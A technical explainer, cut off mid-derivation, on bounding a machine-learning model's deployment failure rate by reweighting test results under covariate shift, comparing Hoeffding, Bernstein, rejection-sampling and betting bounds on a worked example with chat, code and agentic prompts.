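# Estimating deployment failure rates by reweighting test results under covariate shift

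## Why a test failure rate may not hold in deployment, and how weighting corrects it

Reweighting under covariate shift is a statistical method for estimating how often a machine-learning model will fail in use from a test with a different mix of inputs. A developer runs the model on some test inputs, grades the outputs and counts the failures. Users then send inputs in other proportions, with more programming and less small talk, for example. The test failure rate may no longer match the rate in use, even if every grade was correct. To correct for this, the method multiplies each test result by the ratio of its input's frequency in deployment to its frequency in the test, then averages the weighted results. It requires knowledge of which inputs occur in deployment, but no graded outputs from there. This is useful mainly because grading is slow and there are no deployment outputs to grade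 before a release.

The graded inputs form a holdout set, meaning that nobody used them to train the model or to choose between versions of it. They come from the test distribution, P, while the inputs the model receives in use come from the deployment distribution, Q. The failure indicator L is 1 if the model fails on an input and 0 otherwise. The failure rates R_P and R_Q are the probabilities that L = 1 on a random input from P and Q, respectively. The tester decides what counts as a failure, which could be a missed fraud or a chatbot's false statement about a tool it used.

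### The ordinary bound, for one population

If P and Q are the same population, there is a long-established way to bound the failure rate. When a model with true failure rate R is tested on n independent inputs, the number of failures k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, derived limits for an unknown proportion from such a count. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the version for a machine-learning test set. The upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is the largest rate p at which k or fewer failures in n trials have probability at least δ. The bound falls below the true rate only if the test set produces unusually few failures, which happens with probability at most δ.

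When a test finds no failures, we can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. At failure rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). Setting e^(−pn) equal to δ gives p = ln(1/δ)/n, the upper bound at confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this is about 3/n, which is known in drug safety monitoring as the rule of 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule as the way, under regulatory requirements, to cap the risk of a side effect that no trial patient suffered, and notes that it also works for subgroups of patients. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used the same arithmetic for language models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They graded roughly 100,000 responses per model and calculated that a misbehavior with a true rate of about 0.003% would have a 95% chance of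 appearing at least once.

Langford warns against the common shortcut of taking the observed rate plus or minus two standard deviations. With zero observed failures, this gives an interval of zero width around zero, as if the model could never fail. The Clopper–Pearson bound avoids this problem. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) points out that its coverage never falls below the stated level, but that the interval is wider than an approximate one. It is still narrower than the intervals from cruder formulas with a similar guarantee. For 38 errors in 100 examples and a total δ of 0.1 (0.05 on each side), Langford gets an interval from 0.30 to 0.47 by exact calculation and from 0.26 to 0.50 by the square-root formula that textbooks often use. The gap widens as the observed error rate approaches zero, which is where most safety testing happens.

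All of this rests on one assumption that Langford calls unverifiable, that the examples come independently from the distribution in question. A developer who tests on P gets a bound on R_P, and a bigger test set tightens that bound without moving it toward R_Q. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) observe in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* that a guarantee for the source population carries over to the target only if the target's failure rate is no higher, which nobody can assume when a fraud detector moves to a new region.

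Tests of language models seldom use a representative sample of real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe the usual pre-release suite as a mix of handwritten prompts, synthetic prompts and real ones that evaluators picked because they were difficult or adversarial. Such prompts are useful for stress tests but are a poor guide to how often a failure will happen in ordinary use. Even a large sample of real conversations can be unrepresentative. Sheahan and Carroll took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and about 67% of their sample had two user turns or fewer. The failure rates they measured on it predicted production rates least reliably for agentic failures, which are those tied to work in which a model carries out many steps with tools.

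### Covariate shift and the reweighting identity

Under covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the chance of failure on each input stays the same. Reweighting the inputs will not correct for a change in the chance of failure itself, which can happen, for example, when a tool that the model calls behaves differently in production.

The correction uses the importance weight, or density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x under P and Q. An input with weight 10 is ten times as common in deployment as in the test. Let r_P(x) and r_Q(x) be the chance of failure on input x in the test and in deployment. The sums run over all possible inputs and become integrals for continuous inputs.

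1. R_Q = Σ q(x) r_Q(x). This is only the definition of the deployment failure rate. Each input contributes its probability in deployment times the chance of failure on it there.
2. R_Q = Σ q(x) r_P(x). Covariate shift enters at this line, by allowing r_P in place of r_Q.
3. R_Q = Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] r_P(x). This multiplies and divides by p(x), which is legitimate only if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. That requirement is the support condition: every kind of input with positive probability in deployment must also have positive probability in the test distribution.
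4. R_Q = Σ p(x) w(x) r_P(x) = E_P[w L]. The ratio is the weight by definition, and the sum is an average over the test distribution.

So the deployment failure rate equals the average of the weight times the failure indicator over the *test* distribution. Computing this average doesn't require any graded outputs from deployment.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, give essentially this proof for cross-validation, where the tester repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and checks it on the rest. They put no conditions on the measure of error, the model or the training method, so the result covers a simple pass-or-fail score and applies to a large neural network as well as a straight-line fit. They do require the weights to be finite and known. In practice the weights are usually unknown, which causes much of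 the difficulty with the method.

The identity also gives the exact size of the error in the raw test rate. The average weight under P is always 1, because Σ p(x) q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1. It follows that

R_Q − R_P = E_P[(w − 1) L],

and the right-hand side is the covariance between weight and failure in the test distribution. A large change in the inputs does no harm if the model fails equally often on the common and the rare ones. A small change can do a lot of harm if the inputs that become more common are the ones on which the model fails.

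### An example with three kinds of prompt

Suppose a developer tests a language model on 10,000 prompts, of which 80% are chat, 18% are code and 2% are agentic tasks. In deployment the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Prompt type | Test prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Test share | Deployment share | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 5 |
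| Code | 1,800 | 9 | 0.5% | 18% | 30% | 1.667 | 15 |
| Agentic | 200 | 4 | 2% | 2% | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 21 | 0.21% | 100% | 100% | | 60 |

The raw failure rate is 21 in 10,000, or 0.21%. The 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 0.30%, which a developer who ignored the shift might report as a cautious estimate. The weighted estimate is 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%, about twice that bound. The bound is correct for the test population, but the model will be deployed on a different one.

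The corrected estimate in this example depends heavily on a few failures. Two thirds of it comes from four failures among 200 agentic prompts. One fewer agentic failure would have lowered the estimate to 0.5%, and one more would have raised it to 0.7%. One more or one fewer chat failure would change it by less than 0.01 percentage points.

The weights in the table treat x as the prompt's type (chat, code or agentic), so covariate shift has to hold at that level. An agentic prompt in deployment, for example, must be as likely to cause a failure as an agentic prompt in the test. If the agentic tasks in deployment are longer and harder, and the model fails on 3% of them instead of 2%, the true rate is 0.8% and the weighted estimate is too low. This can happen even if the chance of failure on each exact prompt is the same in both places, because the mix of prompts within the agentic group has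 changed. A finer description of the inputs makes covariate shift easier to believe, but it also makes the weights harder to estimate and usually more uneven.

### The plain and the self-normalised estimate

The weighted estimate in the table is the plain one. It adds up w times L over the n test inputs and divides by n:

weighted estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢ Lᵢ.

By the identity above, each term has expected value R_Q, so the average does too. With correct weights the estimate is therefore unbiased at any sample size. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead:

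self-normalised estimate = Σ wᵢ Lᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The two estimates agree in the example because the 10,000 prompts contain the three types in exactly the proportions of P, so the weights add up to 10,000. A random sample would rarely match P exactly. If it included 230 agentic prompts and 7,970 chat prompts, with the code prompts unchanged, the weights would sum to about 10,281. For a model that fails on every prompt, the plain estimate would then be an impossible 102.8%, while the self-normalised estimate would be the correct 100%.

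The price of that good behavior is some bias. The self-normalised estimate is a ratio of two random quantities, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and seldom matters in a large test set. On variance, the comparison depends on the failure rate. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, gives both formulas, which in the notation used here are

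variance of the weighted estimate = (1/n) E_P[(wL − R_Q)²],

variance of the self-normalised estimate ≈ (1/n) E_P[w²(L − R_Q)²].

The second is an approximation for large n. If the true failure rates in the three groups are those in the table, the standard error is 0.207 percentage points for the plain estimate and 0.206 for the self-normalised one, so the two are about equally precise when failures are rare. Both standard errors are well above the 0.08 points that 10,000 graded prompts taken directly from deployment would give. When failures are common, the self-normalised estimate can vary much less than the plain one, as in the example of the model that always fails.

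A practical reason to prefer the self-normalised estimate is that it works with weights that are correct only up to a constant factor. Doubling every weight doubles the plain estimate but doesn't change the self-normalised one. However, Owen notes that the self-normalised estimate needs the support condition in full. The plain estimate doesn't need test coverage of inputs on which the model never fails, because they would contribute zero. This exception is of little use to a tester, who would have to know in advance that the model never fails on those inputs.

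The choice between the plain and self-normalised estimates matters more to someone who can design the test distribution. If the designer could concentrate the test on the inputs that cause failures, the variance of the plain estimate would approach zero. The variance of the self-normalised estimate cannot fall below a positive limit. Owen shows that the best test distribution for the self-normalised estimate puts half of the draws on failures and half elsewhere, because the denominator must also be estimated.

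Neither estimate includes an upper bound on the deployment failure rate. A weighted result in the example can be 0, 0.625, 1.667 or 10, so the total no longer follows a binomial distribution and the Clopper–Pearson calculation does not apply. However, Almeida and colleagues prove that any valid statistical test of whether the mean of wL under P exceeds some limit is also a valid test of whether R_Q exceeds it. Other inequalities can therefore bound the deployment failure rate by bounding the mean of wL, which has a wider range than the unweighted result L.

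### Where the method comes from

This weighting has a precedent in survey statistics. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson showed how to estimate a population total from a sample whose members had unequal but known chances of selection, by weighting each member by the inverse of that chance. If a survey samples rural households at twice the rate of urban ones, each rural answer counts half as much. The test set in the example is a similarly uneven sample, with too many chat prompts and hardly any agentic ones.

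Physicists arrived at the same formula while trying to simulate rare events. Around 1950, Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation was working on nuclear shielding, where a direct simulation would have needed billions of particles to see a few get through. Importance sampling solves this by simulating from a distorted distribution in which the rare event is common, then correcting the result with weights. Owen gives a small modern example, a software project of ten tasks with random durations, and asks how likely it is to take more than 70 days. Direct simulation produced the event twice in 10,000 runs. Stretching all ten tasks fourfold failed because a single run carried 43% of the total weight. Stretching only the four tasks on the critical path, with 200,000 runs, gave a probability of 3.2 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 1% of that value. Kahn and Owen chose the sampling distribution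 themselves and could calculate every weight exactly, which a model tester usually cannot do.

Sugiyama and colleagues take the term covariate shift from Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira studied how to fit a model rather than how to test one. When no setting of a model's parameters can reproduce the truth, the best weight for each observation in a large sample is the population density divided by the density in the observed data, the same ratio w. When the model can reproduce the truth, unweighted fitting is best. For samples of moderate size, the best weighting lies somewhere between these two.

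A good enough model makes weighting largely unnecessary for fitting, but not for estimating failure rates. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous inputs, and if these are more common in deployment, R_Q is higher than R_P however well the developer fitted the model. Sugiyama and colleagues extended the use of weights from fitting to held-out evaluation, and failure-rate estimation builds on that step.

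### What different evidence can establish

If the covariate shift assumption and the support condition hold and the weights are correct, the plain weighted estimate is provably right on average for any model. But no proof can show whether a particular deployment meets those conditions.

Experiments with constructed shifts show how large the errors are with realistic amounts of data and how much they grow when the weights are estimated. They cannot show whether the conditions for weighting hold in a real deployment, because the researcher makes those conditions true by design. In one simulation, Sugiyama and colleagues drew 150 training points centered on 1 and test points centered on 2, and repeated this 1,000 times. Ordinary cross-validation was badly biased, while the weighted version tracked the true error closely. When they used each method to choose a tuning parameter, the test error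 averaged 0.356 with the ordinary version and 0.077 with the weighted one.

In datasets with natural shifts, the researcher has graded outcomes from both populations but hasn't ensured that a given input is equally likely to fail in each, as the covariate-shift assumption requires. Almeida and colleagues include an image-classification task of this kind and say that covariate shift may not hold in it. An accurate estimate on such a dataset is stronger evidence for the method than one in a simulation, but an inaccurate estimate is harder to interpret because either the weights or the assumption could be wrong.

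Forecasting failure rates for a system in use is the most demanding check, because the outcome is the quantity the developer wanted to know. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their predicted misbehavior rates before looking at the production measurements, then ran the same automated graders on real traffic. They started from recent conversations with an earlier model so that the test inputs would already resemble deployment, and they did not use weights. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much inputs and failure chances drift between releases than of how well weighting would correct a badly unrepresentative test set.

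## What theory proves when the weights are known

If the tester knows the weights exactly, bounding the deployment failure rate is a standard problem in statistics. The test gives n independent draws of wL, each between 0 and the maximum weight B. Any inequality that limits how far their average can fall below its mean gives an upper bound on R_Q.

The bounds below apply to any model that the developer fixed before the test, provided that covariate shift and the support condition hold. They differ in what the tester must know about the weights and in how much they tighten when failures are rare. In the example with 10,000 prompts, B is 10 and the weighted estimate, R̂, is 0.6%. At δ = 0.05, the upper bounds on R_Q range from 12.8% down to about 1.2%, all based on the same 21 failures. For comparison, 60 failures among 10,000 prompts drawn directly from deployment would give a Clopper–Pearson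 bound of 0.74%.

### Bounds from the maximum weight

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, needs only the range of a variable. Applied to wL, it gives

R_Q ≤ R̂ + B √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, apply the inequality to weighted losses in this way and note that the margin grows in proportion to the largest weight. In the example, the margin is 10 × √(3.0/20,000), or 12.2 percentage points, and the bound is 12.8%. The bound is loose because the inequality allows for the most variable quantity between 0 and B, which equals 0 half the time and B the other half and has variance B²/4 = 25. The variance of wL in the example is about 0.043, since wL is zero on all but 21 prompts.

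A cruder argument does better. No weight exceeds B, so

R_Q = E_P[wL] ≤ B E_P[L] = B R_P,

and B times the Clopper–Pearson bound on R_P is an upper bound on R_Q. For 21 failures in 10,000 the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.302%, which gives 3.0%. This beats Hoeffding's bound by a factor of four because the binomial calculation takes account of how rare the failures are. It also doesn't require the individual weights, only their maximum. What it gives up is any information about where the failures happened. It treats all 21 as agentic failures with weight 10, although only four of them were.

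### Bounds from the second moment of the weights

Bernstein's inequality replaces Hoeffding's worst-case variance with the actual variance, plus a small term for the range. The variance of wL is at most E_P[w²L], because L² = L, and this in turn is at most E_P[w²], the second moment of the weights. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) writes out the resulting bound for a shift in the frequency of labels, but the algebra is the same for inputs. The one-sided form is

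R_Q ≤ R̂ + √(2 E_P[w²] ln(1/δ)/n) + 2B ln(1/δ)/(3n).

In the example, E_P[w²] = 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.18 × 1.667² + 0.02 × 10² = 2.81. The bound is 0.6 + 4.1 + 0.2 = 4.9%, which is worse than B times Clopper–Pearson because replacing E_P[w²L] with E_P[w²] allows for failure on every input. When failures are common, the ranking reverses. For a model that fails on 30% of test inputs, B times R_P would be 300%, while the Bernstein margin would still be a little over four percentage points.

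The second moment of the weights, E_P[w²], matters most when the weights have no maximum. For two normal distributions, this happens when the deployment distribution has the larger variance. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), proved guarantees for this case under the condition that E_P[w²] is finite. They relate the condition to the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The logarithm of E_P[w²] is the Rényi divergence of order 2 between Q and P, and E_P[w²] also determines the effective sample size. For normal distributions, E_P[w²] is infinite when the deployment variance is at least twice the test variance.

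A tester who knows the weights of the sampled inputs, but not the whole distribution P, must estimate E_P[w²]. A lemma in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) shows that, with high probability, E_P[w²] is at most twice the sample average of w² plus a term of order B² ln(1/δ)/n, so the bound again depends on the maximum weight, B. Some such term is unavoidable because a sample can easily miss a rare input with an enormous weight, which would make its average of w² far too low.

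### Why an upper bound is easier than a lower bound

A safety claim needs an upper bound on the failure rate, and such a bound goes wrong only when the estimate is too low. This helps, because wL is never negative. One failure with a huge weight can push the average far above R_Q, but no single input can pull it down by more than R_Q/n. Maurer (2003), in *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables*, turned this asymmetry into an inequality. For independent draws of a non-negative variable X with mean μ, the chance that the sample average falls at least t below μ is at most

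exp(−n t²/(2 E[X²])).

The range of X appears nowhere in it. The proof is short:

1. For any x ≥ 0, e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. This fails for negative x, so it is where the sign of X matters.
2. For any s > 0, put sX in place of x and take the mean. This gives E[e^(−sX)] ≤ 1 − sμ + s²E[X²]/2, which is at most exp(−sμ + s²E[X²]/2).
3. If the average is at least t below μ, then e^(−sΣXᵢ) is at least e^(−sn(μ − t)). By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most the mean of e^(−sΣXᵢ) divided by e^(−sn(μ − t)). Independence makes that mean a product of n equal factors, so the chance is at most exp(n(−st + s²E[X²]/2)).
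4. The choice s = t/E[X²] makes the expression smallest and gives the result.

With X = wL, E[X²] is E_P[w²L], and the upper bound is R̂ + √(2 E_P[w²L] ln(1/δ)/n). The bound holds even for unbounded weights, as long as E_P[w²L] is finite and the tester knows its value or an upper limit on it. If the true failure rates in the example are those in the table, E_P[w²L] is 0.043 and the bound is 1.1%. If the tester knows only that E_P[w²] = 2.81, the bound is 4.7%. Maurer describes the inequality as slightly weaker than Bernstein's when all the variables have the same mean. The difference is tiny here because E[X²] exceeds the variance by only R_Q², which is 0.00004.

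Guarding against an estimate that is too high is harder, because a single trial with a large weight can produce one. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, where they wanted to use trials of an old control policy to guarantee that a new one would earn at least a certain reward. They judged Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities unsuitable because the weights may have no maximum, so they used Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's. Its margin is √((1 − δ) E_P[w²]/(δn)), which grows with 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). In the example, at δ = 0.05, the margin is 7.3 percentage points, against 4.1 for the exponential inequality with the same information. At δ = 0.001, the margins are 53 points and 6 points.

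In practice the tester doesn't know E_P[w²L], which depends on where the model fails. A maximum weight removes the difficulty. Since w²L is at most B times wL, it follows that E_P[w²L] ≤ B R_Q, and with probability at least 1 − δ

R_Q − R̂ ≤ √(2 B R_Q ln(1/δ)/n).

The unknown rate is now on both sides. Writing c = B ln(1/δ)/n and solving the quadratic in √R_Q gives

R_Q ≤ R̂ + c + √(c² + 2cR̂).

This is called a self-bounding inequality because the mean limits the variance, so a low failure rate cannot come with a large spread. In the example, c is 0.30% and the bound is 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.67 = 1.57%. That is half of what B times Clopper–Pearson gives, because this bound uses the weights of the individual failures.

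The formula has one term that shrinks as 1/n and another, proportional to the square root of the observed rate, that shrinks as 1/√n. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) proves bounds with the same structure for every model in a class at once, so they hold even if a developer chooses the model after seeing the data. A test of one fixed model does not need bounds this general. Much of the paper repairs older proofs. Several publications had relied on the fact that a binomial count is at least its mean with probability above 1/4 when the mean exceeds 1, but Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri found no earlier proof of it in the machine-learning literature.

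The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which Almeida and colleagues include in their comparisons, uses the same information and is somewhat sharper. Among all variables between 0 and B with a given mean, the hardest case is one that takes only the values 0 and B, so the tester can convert the weighted failures into full-weight ones. In the example, the weights of the 21 failures add up to 60, which is equivalent to six failures of weight 10. To test whether R_Q could equal r, the tester compares these six failures with a binomial count of n trials at rate r/B. The method rules out r when e ≈ 2.718 times the probability of six or fewer failures in that count is at most δ. A second criterion, based on Hoeffding's original exponential bound, can also rule out r, but it is slightly weaker in this example. The resulting upper bound on R_Q is 1.4%.

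### Rejection sampling

A different approach is to turn the test set into a sample from deployment and then use the ordinary binomial bound. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, do this with rejection sampling, a technique that John von Neumann published in 1951. For each test input the tester draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the input if the number is at most w/B. The chance that a given draw from the test distribution is x and survives is

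p(x) × w(x)/B = q(x)/B.

Summed over all x, this probability is 1/B, so about n/B inputs survive. Each survivor is x with probability q(x), as if it had come from deployment. Its failure indicator is still 0 or 1, and under covariate shift its chance of failure is the same as in deployment. The Clopper–Pearson bound computed from the survivors is therefore a valid bound on R_Q.

In the example, the tester keeps every agentic prompt, one code prompt in six and one chat prompt in sixteen. On average that leaves 200 agentic, 300 code and 500 chat prompts, which matches the deployment mix. The expected number of failures among them is 4 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 6. Six failures among 1,000 prompts give a bound of 1.2%, the lowest guaranteed figure in the example. The discarded nine tenths of the data have low weights and contribute little to the estimate. Discarding them helps because the tester can then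 use an exact binomial calculation instead of an inequality that has to hold for every distribution between 0 and B.

The bound depends on the random draw. All four agentic failures are always kept, but the number of chat and code failures kept varies. In about 96% of draws, the total is between four and eight, which gives a bound between 0.9% and 1.4%. Two testers with identical data could honestly report either figure. Park and colleagues draw the random numbers only once, and their guarantee covers the risk of an unlucky draw as well as an unlucky test set. A tester who repeated the draw and reported the lowest result would lose that guarantee.

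Rejection sampling also wastes data when a few unusual inputs make B large. If one rare type of prompt had weight 100, only about 100 of the 10,000 prompts would be kept, even if nearly all the other weights were close to 1. Almeida and colleagues developed their method to avoid this by keeping every test input and weighting its loss.

### Betting against a failure rate

Their method computes an upper bound on R_Q using a general technique for bounded variables from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. The technique is to bet repeatedly against a proposed value of the mean. If that value is right, the bets are fair and have no expected profit, so a large profit is evidence against it.

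1. The tester picks a rate r to test and starts with a capital of K₀ = 1.
2. Before looking at test result i, the tester chooses a stake νᵢ between 0 and 1. It may depend on earlier results but not on this one or later ones.
3. The result then changes the capital to Kᵢ = Kᵢ₋₁ × (1 − νᵢ(wᵢLᵢ − r)/B). The capital grows a little with every success and shrinks with a failure whose weight exceeds r. It cannot become negative, because wᵢLᵢ is at most B and the stake is at most 1.
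4. If R_Q is r or higher, the mean of wᵢLᵢ is at least r, so the capital does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then says that the chance of it ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ.
5. If the capital does reach 1/δ, which is 20 at δ = 0.05, the tester rules out r. A higher r would have made every multiplier larger, so if the stakes don't depend on r, all higher rates are ruled out too. The upper bound is the lowest rate at which the capital reaches 1/δ.

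Suppose the tester in the example stakes 0.5 every time and tests a rate of 2%. Each success multiplies the capital by 1.001. A chat failure multiplies it by 0.970, a code failure by 0.918 and an agentic failure by 0.501. After 9,979 successes and 21 failures, the capital is about 488, so the tester can rule out 2%. If the tester tests a rate of 1% with the same stakes, the final capital is 3.3, below the 20 needed to rule it out. The final capital is 20 at a rate of 1.36%, so the upper bound is about 1.4%. With a constant stake, the order of the results doesn't affect the final capital.

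The choice of stakes affects only how tight the bound is. Its validity doesn't depend on them, so the tester is free to learn from the data along the way. Almeida and colleagues use the rule

νᵢ = min{1, √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n σ̂²ᵢ₋₁))},

where σ̂²ᵢ₋₁ is a running estimate of the variance of wL/B from the earlier results. The stakes are high when this variance is small. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of the betting framework, and argues that good stakes give intervals close to the best possible. In simulations, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas got much narrower intervals than those from Hoeffding's inequality or from versions of Bernstein's that estimate the variance. Almeida and colleagues found the same ranking for weighted losses in their fraud experiments, where betting came closest to the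 permitted error rate. In one of the three target populations it exceeded that rate by about 0.25 percentage points, probably because of errors in the estimated weights.

However, those experiments permitted a false-positive rate of 5%, and the rule for the stakes looks less suitable when failures are rare and some have a large weight. In the example, about 700 successes at the start would raise the stake to its limit of 1. An agentic failure at that point would multiply the capital by r/B, or 0.002 for a tested rate of 2%, leaving almost none of it. The result would then depend heavily on when the four agentic failures occurred. Limiting the stake to 0.5 avoids this, since no single failure can then remove more than about half of the capital.

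Order can also matter when the test set consists of blocks from different sources. If the first block is easy, the capital may reach 1/δ before the harder inputs arrive. Almeida and colleagues recommend shuffling the data many times and averaging the capital over the shuffles, which preserves the guarantee.

### When the test finds no failures

If no test input fails, every value of wL is zero whatever the weights are. The Clopper–Pearson bound on R_P is then about 3/n at 95% confidence, so the bound on R_Q is about 3B/n. Rejection sampling gives the same bound, because it applies the rule of 3 to the roughly n/B inputs it keeps. In the example, a test with no failures would give a bound of 0.30%. Weighting therefore multiplies the required sample size by B. To show that fewer than 0.01% of deployment inputs fail, a tester would need about 30,000 results with no failures from deployment,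 or 300,000 from a test set with a maximum weight of 10.

No method can do much better without further assumptions, because the model might fail only on the inputs with the maximum weight. Suppose it fails on 1.5% of agentic prompts and never on anything else. Its deployment failure rate is 0.3%, and the chance of no failures in 200 agentic prompts is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. A method that reported less than 0.3% after a test with no failures would be wrong about this model too often.

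The sample variance of wL is also zero after a clean test. The normal approximation, which adds 1.64 standard errors to the estimate, therefore fails by giving an upper bound of zero, as the two-standard-deviation shortcut does for an unweighted test. Because the variance of wL comes almost entirely from failures, it can't be estimated reliably from a test without any, and the zero sample variance adds no information beyond the failure count.

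Empirical Bernstein bounds, which estimate the variance from the sample, guard against this with an extra term for the range. In the form that Almeida and colleagues use, with s for the sample standard deviation of wL, the bound is

R_Q ≤ R̂ + s √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7B ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The first two terms are zero after a test with no failures, so the bound equals the third term, which is 0.86% in the example. This bound is valid but almost three times as high as it needs to be.

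### The bounds compared

This table applies each method to the 10,000 prompts at δ = 0.05, first with the 21 failures and then with none.

| Method | What the tester must know | Bound with 21 failures | Bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Sampled weights, B | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Bernstein | Sampled weights, B, E_P[w²] | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| B times Clopper–Pearson | B | 3.0% | 0.30% |
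| Empirical Bernstein | Sampled weights, B | 2.0% | 0.86% |
| Self-bounding inequality | Sampled weights, B | 1.6% | 0.60% |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | Sampled weights, B | 1.4% | 0.30% |
| Betting, constant stake of 0.5 | Sampled weights, B | 1.4% | 0.60% |
| Rejection sampling, typical draw | Sampled weights, B | 1.2% | 0.30% |
| Normal approximation (no guarantee) | Sampled weights | 0.94% | 0% |

The methods can rank differently in other cases. If all the failures had been agentic, B times Clopper–Pearson would have matched or beaten every other method in the table that has a guarantee. In their fraud experiments, Almeida and colleagues got consistently less conservative results from betting than from rejection sampling, though they say rejection sampling may be less conservative in individual cases. A tester who tried every method and reported the lowest bound would need to divide δ among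 them, so it is better to choose one method before the test.

Every guaranteed bound in the table requires B, which is often the least certain number in the calculation. The largest weight in the sample is only a lower limit on B. Setting B to 30 instead of 10 as a precaution would raise the self-bounding figure from 1.6% to 2.9%. Almeida and colleagues ran a similar check, multiplying their estimate of B by factors of up to 3, and the betting test became steadily more conservative. The normal approximation didn't change because it doesn't use B, but it is valid only in the limit of large samples. Almeida and colleagues also discuss a bound by Kuzborskij and Szepesvári for the self-normalised estimate, which requires E_P[w²] instead of a maximum weight.

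Reducing the variance of wL might also tighten the bound. The average weight is known to be 1, so if the sampled weights average more than that, the tester could correct the estimate downward, a technique called a control variate. Almeida and colleagues tried it and got more conservative results, because they had to set aside half the data to work out the size of the correction, and because the correction can widen the range of the losses. The technique helps little when failures are rare. In the example, even the ideal correction would remove less than 2% of the variance, since the weights of the 9,979 successes contain almost no information about the 21 failures.

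### Growing test sets and several models

Most of these bounds assume that the tester chose n in advance. A developer might instead keep grading outputs and recomputing the bound until it falls below a target, and each check is another chance for the bound to be wrong. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, prove for unweighted errors that if the safety margin shrinks faster than √(ln ln n/n), the true error rate will exceed the limit at infinitely many sample sizes, with probability 1. The usual margins do shrink faster than this, as 1/√n.

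They also give a bound that holds at every sample size simultaneously and needs neither a maximum weight nor a known second moment. With w̄ for the average sampled weight and W for the sum of the squared sampled weights, it is

R_Q ≤ R̂ + (1 − w̄) + (1/n) √(2(W + ρ) ln(1 + √((W + ρ)/ρ)/(2δ))),

where ρ is a positive number that the tester fixes before seeing any data. The proof looks at the successes instead of the failures. The variable w(1 − L) is non-negative with mean 1 − R_Q, so an upper bound on R_Q amounts to a lower bound on the weighted success rate. That is the hard direction, in which a few large weights can inflate the average. Hultberg and colleagues deal with it through the inequality exp(x − x²/2) ≤ 1 + x for x ≥ 0, which offsets each large weight by its own observed square. A sample that contains a huge weight thus automatically gets a wider margin.

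However, the bound does not get tighter when failures are rarer. With ρ set by the paper's formula for a sample of about 10,000, the bound is 5.4% in the example, similar to Bernstein's. It is mainly useful when the weights have no credible maximum.

If the weights have a maximum, the betting method allows early stopping, because Ville's inequality applies to the capital at every step. With a constant stake of 0.5 and a target rate of 2%, a tester in the example could stop after grading about 3,000 prompts if none failed. The prompts would have to be in random order, so that the early ones represent the whole test distribution.

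Testing several versions of a model on the same inputs creates a similar problem, because the best result may be due to luck. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of versions. For 100 versions at an overall δ of 0.05, the bound after a clean test rises from about 3B/n to 7.6B/n. Aldirawi and colleagues analyse a rule that picks one of m settings by its test results, and show that its expected error can exceed the target by an amount of order √(ln m/n), even without weights. For 100 settings and 10,000 unweighted results, their guarantee allows an excess of 1.8 percentage points, and a maximum weight of 10 raises the main term tenfold. To tune a detection threshold without dividing δ, Almeida and colleagues fix the order of the candidate thresholds in advance, starting with the safest, and stop at the first one that fails the test.

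### False positives and other conditional rates

Some failure rates cover only inputs with a particular correct answer. A fraud detector's false-positive rate, for example, is the share of legitimate transactions that it flags. Weighting the legitimate test transactions by w and averaging gives the wrong rate if fraud is more or less common in deployment than in the test. The correct weight for a legitimate transaction is w times the ratio of the share of legitimate transactions in the test to their share in deployment, and the deployment share is unknown without labels from deployment.

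Almeida and colleagues get around this by rewriting the question. Let A be the group of interest and r the rate to test. The claim that the failure rate within A exceeds r is equivalent to

E_Q[L 1_A + r (1 − 1_A)] > r,

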